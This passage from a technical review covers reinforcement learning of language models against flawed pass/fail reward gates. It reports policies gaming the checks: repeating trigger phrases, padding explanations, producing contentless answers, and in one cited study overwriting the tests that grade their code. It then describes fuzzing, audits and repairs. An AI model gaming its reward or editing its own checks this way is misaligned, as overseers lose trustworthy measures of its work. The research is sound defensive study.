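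When the gate accepted approximate answers, nearly every output passed within about 50 steps, so the groups no longer gave any training signal and the policy stopped improving. The polite opening word had a similar effect. The policy put the word in front of ordinary working, which was mostly correct, and training no longer pushed it to improve.

The programming language caused a collapse. The policy began to write what looked like a program followed by an invented result, rather than just inserting the language's name into its usual answers, and it stopped doing the arithmetic that it had been able to do.

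Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the gate accepted, keeping only those above the correct answer or only those below it. The new gate accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training with it produced worse policies, especially for OLMo3-7B. The researchers suggest that a one-sided error pushes the policy to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

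The same patterns appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But the task was simple and the researchers chose the errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real classifier makes the worst kind of error.

### Why the error rate didn't predict the damage

Egashira and colleagues ran 51 more training runs to find out what separates a plateau from a collapse. In each one, the gate accepted every output that contained a particular three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo3-7B's outputs before training. For each phrase t, they also measured its conditional advantage:

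C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain t

A*(y) is the advantage that output y would receive from the perfect checker. C(t) is therefore positive if outputs with the phrase tend to be better than other outputs to the same question, and negative if they tend to be worse. Four of the phrases illustrate the results:

| Share of outputs with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
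|---:|---:|---:|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The share of outputs with the phrase is close to the gate's initial error rate, since most outputs are wrong at first. Two gates with almost the same rate, 12.8% and 12.1%, led to a collapse in one case and a plateau in the other. The phrase that caused the collapse came from the instructions, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering it.

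Frequency matters because a policy has to produce a phrase before training can reinforce it. If outputs were independent, a group of four would contain the 12.8% phrase 42% of the time and the 5.9% phrase 22% of the time. When a phrase is rare and tends to appear in wrong answers, the policy learns correct arithmetic first, and the phrase disappears because correct outputs seldom contain it. When a phrase tends to appear in correct answers, it spreads with them even if it starts out rare. Learning then stops early because every output contains the phrase and passes.

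Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding as damage that follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. This product combines the right two factors and distinguishes the collapse from the plateau, which the error rate can't do, but it isn't a reliable scale of damage. Among the four phrases, the largest product belongs to the one with a frequency of 12.1%, which caused only a plateau. The product smallest in magnitude belongs to a phrase that did hardly any harm, despite the product's negative sign. Egashira and colleagues say only that both factors matter. A designer can use a few thousand labelled outputs to measure both factors before training, but only for a trigger they already suspect.

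An error that happens only some of the time can be much safer. When outputs that named the programming language passed 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but the policies no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, they stopped exploiting the error, and training went almost as well as with the perfect checker. A wrong answer that named the language then earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earned 1, so the policies still gained by getting the arithmetic right. A learned classifier offers less protection, because it makes the same error every time it sees the same output. If a feature fools it in half of the outputs that have the feature, the policy may learn to produce outputs from that half.

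Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty gate with the perfect checker on some training steps. One step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker on every second step, which over 500 steps would mean 64,000 true labels. In most cases the policy still learned to produce the trigger in every output, combined with correct arithmetic. The faulty gate then accepted everything and gave no signal, so the policy learned only from the perfect checker.

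### Rewards that measured the wrong thing accurately

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence about contracts that are too narrow, in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained Qwen3-4B to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked an action. Each decision followed from a list of rules about ten features, such as the user's role and whether a message contained passwords. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program could work out exactly which features had determined each decision.

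The exact reward compares those features with the ones the explanation cites. Precision is the share of cited features that mattered, and recall is the share of a complete reason that the explanation covers. The reward is their harmonic mean, minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. If three features settle a decision and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, its precision is 0.375, its recall is 1 and its reward is 0.55.

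Training on the exact reward raised the policy's score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on systems that it had not seen before. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained on seven imperfect rewards and logged the exact reward alongside. The table gives the exact reward at the end, with two values where they ran two seeds. Selection error and sign come from an audit of each reward:

| Training reward | Selection error | Sign | Steps without signal, of 150 | Exact reward after training |
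|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Exact | 0 | – | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.209 | Optimistic | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | Optimistic | 75 | 0.692 |
| States the right decision | 0.453 | Optimistic | 137 | 0.714 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.036 | Optimistic | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.192 | Pessimistic | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
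| One rule missing | 0.066 | Pessimistic | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 26 | 0.865 |

When the reward depended only on whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, the policy learned to cite nearly every feature. In one of the two runs, it finished with a training reward of 0.940 on the held-out cases, while its exact reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. This required no classifier error, because a list of every feature is enough to settle the decision. The explanations did not get longer, so a monitor that tracked length would have missed the change.

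The reward for stating the right decision is the closest of the seven to a pass/fail gate. Almost every output passed from the start, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no signal. The exact reward finished at 0.714, within measurement error of its starting value. The main drawback was therefore missing the improvement that the exact reward would have produced.

Three of the imperfect rewards did little or no harm. Their scores were inaccurate but mostly ranked the explanations in the right order, and training within a group depends mainly on the order. The evidence is a little weaker for the reward that treated similar features as the same, because one of its two runs lost more than the researchers' limit for harmless errors. A gate is more sensitive to this kind of error, because scores that are all slightly too high push some bad outputs over the threshold.

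### An audit before training, and what failed to replicate

The audit can be run without a policy. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations of six kinds, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones, for 60 decisions. They computed the exact reward for each explanation and compared it with the imperfect reward being tested. Selection error is the chance that the imperfect reward favours the worse of two explanations whose exact rewards differ, with ties counting as half. The sign is optimistic if the imperfect reward is too high on average and pessimistic if it is too low.

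In the original runs, the loss of exact reward compared with training on the exact reward was roughly:

k × selection error × share of steps with a signal

Here k was 1.81 for optimistic rewards and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the run that ended at 0.667, the formula gives a loss of 0.21, close to the actual loss of 0.20. But Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula after these runs, so it did not predict this result.

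The researchers expected the policy to exploit the language model that read the explanations, because at the start of training it gave an average reward of 0.884 when the exact reward was 0.731. But the audit found few ranking errors and a slightly pessimistic sign, and the run ended level with the exact-reward runs. The researchers tried only one such judge, in one run.

When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with different software and two base models, the losses were smaller. The reward that encouraged padding had caused an average loss of 0.218 in the original runs, but the loss in ten new runs ranged from 0.017 to 0.096. In the first new run, the loss was 0.084, while the formula had predicted 0.311. They tested whether the number of trained parameters or the numerical precision of the weights could explain the gap, and neither did.

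The direction of the effect replicated better. All ten new runs lost exact reward, seven by more than two standard errors, and all ten cited more features than the comparison runs. Optimistic rewards again did more damage for a given selection error, but the ratio, estimated at 3.2, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 10.5. Training on 14 real access policies was inconclusive because the task was so easy that even the exact reward gave no signal on 85 of 150 steps.

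A designer can reasonably use this audit to reject a bad gate, but not to predict how much damage a gate will do. The audit's result also depends on its test examples. It detected the weakness to padding because the researchers had included padded explanations. Zhao and colleagues learned about contentless answers only after a policy had produced them, and their judge would probably have passed an audit that used only ordinary wrong answers.

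### Errors that did little harm

Some false acceptances only inflate the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang in which a policy learned to write programs that had to pass a set of weak tests. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, probably because the tests missed different mistakes on different problems, so the policy had no general trick to learn.

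In other experiments, the gate had an exploitable error but the policy did not learn to exploit it. The small verifier that Huang and colleagues used without fine-tuning accepted lone symbols 23.6% of the time in direct tests, but their policy never exploited this. They suspect that the policy was too weak to find the error. Egashira and colleagues also trained an instruction-tuned model with the gate that accepted any mention of the programming language. The model never mentioned the language, so the gate made no errors and training went normally. When their gate accepted wrong answers of a certain length, most policies had trouble producing that length, and the error only delayed their learning.

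A short run without exploitation is weak evidence that a gate is safe. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers gave a judge eight biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. In another, only two of eight models learned to overwrite the tests that graded their code. After researchers fine-tuned six models on data in which 1.2% of examples contained this trick, two of them started using it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. A policy can therefore learn an exploit from its training data even if it would not have discovered it alone.

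From 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and repeat it. Random errors mostly slow learning, but exploitable false acceptances can cause a plateau or a collapse even when they are rare at first. Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit fall in between in severity. For example, reference answers copied from a model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the labels and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them.

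The experiments reviewed here fit that conclusion, but they cover a narrow range of cases. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several central results come from a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. None of the studies trained agents on long tasks. Most of the checkers had a reference answer or a set of tests, which a gate for medical summaries would not have. Today's most capable models are much stronger than the policies in these experiments and may find errors that those policies missed.

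## Checking a gate before and during training, and repairing it

Zhao and colleagues wrote ten contentless responses after their training run collapsed. Testing the judge on these responses before training would have exposed its flaw. A developer can look for such errors before training by trying to fool the gate. During training, they can compare the gate's decisions with a trusted source's labels for what the current policy writes. The second check is more important because nobody can anticipate everything a policy might learn to do.

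### Probing the gate before training

Software engineers often test a program by fuzzing it, which means feeding it large numbers of altered or malformed inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to the programs that supply rewards in reinforcement learning. Ray started from tasks with known answers and altered those answers in specific ways to generate wrong outputs. Some wrong mathematics answers mentioned the right number early but gave a different final answer, and some wrong programs just printed the expected result.

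Two checkers then judged every output, one with deliberate bugs and one with stricter rules. If the buggy checker accepts an output that the strict one rejects, the developer knows where to look for a bug. The table gives averages over ten random samples of cases:

| Task | Wrong outputs per sample | Accepted by buggy checker | Accepted by strict checker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics answers | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
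| Requests to other software | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Short programs | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray also added the missing rules one at a time. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false acceptances from 83.3% to 23.3%. Checking for contradictory answers did not reduce them further, and a tighter numerical comparison eliminated the rest. A developer can test rules this way to decide which fix to make first.

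Ray warns that a rate of zero covers only the generated cases. The strict checkers and the altered outputs were based on the same list of bugs, which gave those checkers an advantage. A gate can also score zero by rejecting everything. The existing tool jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong requests, but only because it couldn't read any of them. The probes should therefore include acceptable outputs in unusual forms, which Ray's main tests of requests and programs lacked.

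These checkers were short programs with planted bugs, and Ray did not train a language model against them. A learned gate has no strict version to compare it with, so the developer needs probes whose correct labels are known from how they were made. These can be near misses and degenerate outputs like those in the training data, but they must be new because the gate may have memorised the old ones. The developer can also use these probes for the ranking audit that Arunkumar and colleagues designed.

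A fixed list of probes is only a start, and more can be found by altering earlier probes or by searching. When Ray kept the wrong outputs that had fooled the buggy checkers and altered them again, every resulting case exposed a bug. Gupta and Joshi describe a search for short strings that make a language model judge accept a wrong answer. The strings it found raised the false acceptance rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic strings produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama models, and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

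### Auditing the current policy

Once training starts, the developer can audit the gate in four steps:

1. At regular intervals, and whenever the acceptance rate jumps, sample one output from the current policy for each of several hundred held-out prompts.
2. Run the gate, then choose accepted and rejected outputs at random, for example 100 accepted and 50 rejected.
3. Have the oracle label each output without seeing the gate's verdict. It should record both whether the output satisfies the contract and whether it has the intended behaviour.
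4. Plot the acceptance rate and the true success rate on the same chart.

If a is the acceptance rate, f the share of accepted outputs that lack the intended behaviour, and m the share of rejected outputs that have it, then:

true success = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m

Suppose three audits of one training run give these results:

| | Start | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 75% | 95% |
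| Failures among accepted outputs | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Good outputs among rejected ones | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| True success | 42% | 62.5% | 38.5% |

The acceptance rate rises throughout training, but the policy is worse at step 400 than at the start. By then the gate accepts 93% of outputs without the intended behaviour, up from 7%, although nobody changed the gate.

Auditing a small sample leaves as much uncertainty as setting a threshold from one. If an audit finds no failures in 100 accepted outputs, the true failure share could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, since the chance of finding none at that share is 0.97^100, or 4.8%. If 10 of the 100 are failures, the 95% interval runs from roughly 5% to 18%.

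Detecting a change between two audits is harder. With 100 accepted outputs in each, a rise in the failure share from 5% to 10% would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. Detecting that rise 80% of the time takes about 430 labels per audit, while detecting a rise from 5% to 20% equally often takes only about 75. Audits of 100 outputs will therefore usually catch a collapse but often miss a slow decline. If each label takes five minutes, an audit of 150 outputs takes about twelve hours of expert time.

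*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of auditing both the answers a gate accepts and those it rejects. The researchers trained a small language model to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims, and a program generated for each claim judged the answers. One researcher checked 177 of the trained models' answers by hand. The programs had accepted 101 of them, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid. With samples this small, as many as 7% of accepted answers could be wrong. The sample also combined several models, so it can't show whether errors became more common during training.

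Zouak and colleagues report the 2 errors among 101 accepted answers as a false-accept rate of 2.0%. That figure is one minus the precision, whereas the false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that are accepted. The two are almost equal if the programs accept half of the policy's answers. If they accept 95%, and the error rates among accepted and rejected answers stay the same, they let through 28% of all wrong answers. Calculating the false-accept rate requires labels on rejected answers, which the developer can also use to check whether the gate is rejecting correct ones.

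### Why old validation data is not enough

A validation set sampled from the policy before training can't replace these audits. Training moves the policy towards the gate's errors, and the old outputs may contain no examples of them. If 1 in 1,000 of the original policy's outputs contains a phrase that always fools the gate, a validation set of 300 outputs has a 74% chance of not including the phrase.

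*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, recommends labelling outputs from the first and last checkpoints in the same way and reporting both error rates.

Some tasks allow a continuous audit with almost no extra work. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, rewarding it with a larger model's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct. They also checked all 25,600 training outputs against an answer key, but did not use the results in the reward. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below true accuracy for all 100 steps, so there was no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward.

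A second run used only problems that the original model usually failed. This time the average reward was too high, at 0.28 against a true accuracy of 17%. Yet a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted only 65% of the correct answers, along with 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. A gate can therefore be too strict even when the average score is too high, which is another reason to measure both kinds of error directly.

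Even when a task has no answer key, some properties of the outputs may be worth tracking. When Arunkumar and colleagues used a reward that encouraged padding, the number of features cited in explanations diverged from that in the other runs within the first third of training. A sudden change in length, repeated phrases or the number of claims is a good reason to bring the next audit forward, though it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

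### Auditing the right property

The oracle has to label the contract separately from the intended behaviour, because a perfect gate can look broken when a developer measures it against overall success. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show why for tasks that require two properties. They measure a gate's score by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If q is the share of failures that already have the gate's property and lack only the other one, then:

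AUC = (1 − q) × AUC on failures of the gate's own property + q × AUC on the other failures

A perfect gate has an AUC of 1 on the first kind of failure and 0.5 on the second, because it tests only for its property and, in the second kind, both outputs have it. Its overall AUC is therefore 1 − q/2. As the policy learns to produce outputs with that property, q approaches 1 and the AUC falls towards 0.5.

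In a simplified engine-design task, the AUC of an exact feasibility check fell from 0.833 to 0.515 after training, even though the check still judged feasibility perfectly. The policy had learned to propose feasible engines, and nearly all its remaining failures broke the weight requirement. Similarly, once a summariser stops contradicting its sources, most of its bad summaries will be vague or incomplete. A gate for contradictions will correctly accept these, and retraining it to reject them would change what it is meant to check without anyone having decided to.

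### Measuring what the policy has just learned

Failures can be hard to notice among thousands of outputs that were already good. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked only at what had changed. This is the list-of-criteria experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, and it covered science questions as well as medical ones. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint. They then measured the share of this new credit that all three members of a reference panel rejected:

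| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, only 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts on medical criteria were false acceptances, according to the panel's majority vote. By the end of training, the panel unanimously rejected most of the policy's newly credited criteria, which the low initial rate gave little reason to expect.

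A developer with a single gate can apply the same measure to prompts whose outputs have just started to pass. But the share of these outputs that are bad can be high even if the policy hasn't changed. Suppose a policy always answers half the prompts well and passes, and always answers the other half badly but passes 10% of the time at random. Only the bad answers can switch from failing to passing, so every newly accepted output is bad. The share can also rise when learning slows, because real improvements become rarer while the gate's random errors continue.

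Two other results in this study support the conclusion that the policy was exploiting the weak judge. The training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it treated something unstated in the answer as if it were stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match, such as an answer that was only on the right topic. The proportions were similar for the weak and strong judges. A designer can avoid some partial matches by never joining two requirements with "and" in one contract.

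They also found a stopping signal that takes less compute. They had the policy write answers with the list of criteria in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers dropped when the list was removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to follow the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak reward, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of the run. The signal can show when a policy has stopped learning the criteria, but not that the criteria themselves are poor.

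### Verifiers kept out of training

A panel like this can also check far more outputs than people have time to read. Wan and colleagues propose passing every accepted output to several verifiers that the policy never trained against, and reporting the share they reject. They also suggest comparing the gains between the first and last checkpoints:

share of the gain that transfers = panel's gain / training verifier's gain

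If the gate's acceptance rate rises by 50 percentage points and the panel's rises by 15, the ratio of the panel's gain to the gate's is 0.3. A ratio near 1 means the panel's judgments support the improvement, and a negative ratio means the panel accepts less of the policy's output than before, even though the gate accepts more. The ratio is unreliable when the gate's gain is small, so the developer should also report both gains.

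This method's weakness is that different verifiers often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models and found that it carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Choosing judges from different developers makes their errors somewhat less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. At 0.34, three judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.34, or about 2.9, so adding a different kind of check, such as a database lookup or a human reader, is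 usually better than adding more judges.

A policy can also learn to fool judges it wasn't trained against. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies trained against judges that reason before answering also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used to measure true quality. A rejection by the panel is a good reason to have a person read the output. The panel's approval is weaker evidence, so people should also check a random sample of outputs that both the gate and the panel accept.

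### Choosing a repair

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Because the evidence on repairs is so limited, a developer has to audit the gate again after any repair.

The easiest option is to stop training and return to the checkpoint with the highest audited success, which for the weak medical judge would have been near step 200. This gives up any later improvement and leaves the gate as flawed as before. If the developer uses small audits to pick the best of ten checkpoints, that checkpoint's measured success will probably be too high because luck influenced the choice. Collecting new labels for the chosen checkpoint corrects this.

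Refitting the threshold also takes little work, but it helps only if the failures score lower than the good outputs. Suppose an audit finds 10 failures among 100 accepted outputs. If nine of the failures and only four of the good outputs score below 0.55, raising the threshold to 0.55 is a good trade. If all ten failures score above 0.95, no useful threshold will remove them.

A refit is most useful when the prompts have changed and the policy isn't exploiting the gate. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their judge on mathematics, then recalibrated it with 100 labelled programs. This reduced the average gap between its predicted probabilities and its true accuracy on code from 0.142 to 0.090. They also recommend recalibrating for the hard mathematics problems, but did not test it there.

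A stronger KL penalty requires no labels, but it slows genuine improvement. It kept policies more honest in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, where the reference model was mostly honest. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that reward hacking still occurs with such penalties, and Moya and colleagues proved that no penalty can guarantee fewer failures without losing correct outputs. The developer should also check which model the penalty uses as its reference. If it is a recent copy of the policy that already exploits the gate, a stronger penalty will help preserve the exploit.

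Another option is to give the policy fewer chances to find the gate's errors, by filtering a fixed dataset or using DPO instead of GRPO. Cundy and Gleave got much less deception this way with the same kind of detector. But the policy also learns less from its own attempts, which matters most on tasks where the existing data contains few good examples.

### Retraining the gate without making it worse

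If the failures share a feature and violate the contract, the developer can add them to the gate's training data. In the best test of this repair, described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers searched for strings that fooled a pass/fail judge, then fine-tuned the judge on them with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. Over ten training runs, false acceptances fell from an average of 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets.

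The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so much of the improvement in the average came from preventing a few very bad runs. A new search found strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The experiment used one pairing of policy and judge, and a stronger policy might find the remaining errors on its own.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds of this retraining cycle, with a trusted reward model providing the true scores. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the gains began to level off after three. Starting each new policy from the original model was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for optimisation. With a gate, restarting also removes any exploit the policy has already learned.

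Retraining on the current policy's outputs alone can damage a gate that was working well. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with small classifiers that checked whether programs for processing heart recordings stayed within time and memory limits. The classifiers ranked every program within the limits above every program outside them (an AUC of 1). By the end of training, the policies rarely broke the limits, so their outputs contained few examples of the failures the classifiers had to recognise.

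When Cieślak and Łubiński retrained the classifiers with labels for overall success, their AUC on the original policies' outputs fell by between 0.09 and 0.48. With correct labels for the limits, one of the four still lost 0.235. Mixing in an equal number of outputs from the original policies kept the AUC at 1 for all four. These were small classifiers on one benchmark, and nobody used the retrained versions for further reinforcement learning, but the remedy is easy to apply. A developer should keep all labelled failures from earlier policies and include them in each retraining.

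Which old examples the developer keeps also matters. In a separate test on short texts, a classifier trained with only eight examples of the relevant failure had an AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 random examples raised the AUC to 0.550, while adding 80 examples of the failure raised it to 0.606. After retraining, the developer has to set a new threshold and repeat the original probes, because the new version may fail at something the old one could do.

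When the gate accepts a bad answer that satisfies the contract, a different repair is needed. In the strong-judge medical run, judges who compared answers without the list of criteria rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher on completeness, on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower on factual correctness and 2.91 points lower on conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in such lists rewarded answers for including something, while 8.6% went to correctness and things an answer should avoid.

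The designer then has to widen the contract or add a second gate, such as one that rejects summaries omitting a serious side effect. Either choice requires new labels and a new validation set. A second gate is usually easier to maintain because labellers can still judge one property at a time. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for what an answer must avoid, but have not tested whether this would prevent the decline.

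A developer who can afford labels throughout training can also use them in the policy's updates, either by correcting the updates as Moya and colleagues did or by replacing the gate with a perfect checker on some steps. For everyone else, the audit results suggest what to do next:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rises while audited success falls | The policy is exploiting the gate | Stop, return to the best audited checkpoint, and label the accepted failures against the contract |
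| Accepted failures violate the contract and share a feature | Exploitable error in the classifier | Retrain the gate on new and old failures, set a new threshold, and restart the policy |
| Accepted failures satisfy the contract, for example through padding or vagueness | The contract is too narrow | Widen the contract or add a second gate |
| Nearly every output passes and audited success is high | The gate has nothing left to teach | Stop, or switch to harder prompts or a quality score |
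| Many rejected outputs are good | The threshold is too strict, or the outputs have changed | Refit the threshold on current outputs, and retrain the gate if that isn't enough |
| The gate and the panel approve, but people don't | The verifiers share an error, or the contract is too narrow | Label the disputed outputs against the contract, and add a different kind of check if they violate it |
| The gate predicts overall success less well, but its errors on the contract haven't increased | The policy now fails in other ways | Leave the gate alone and address the other failures |
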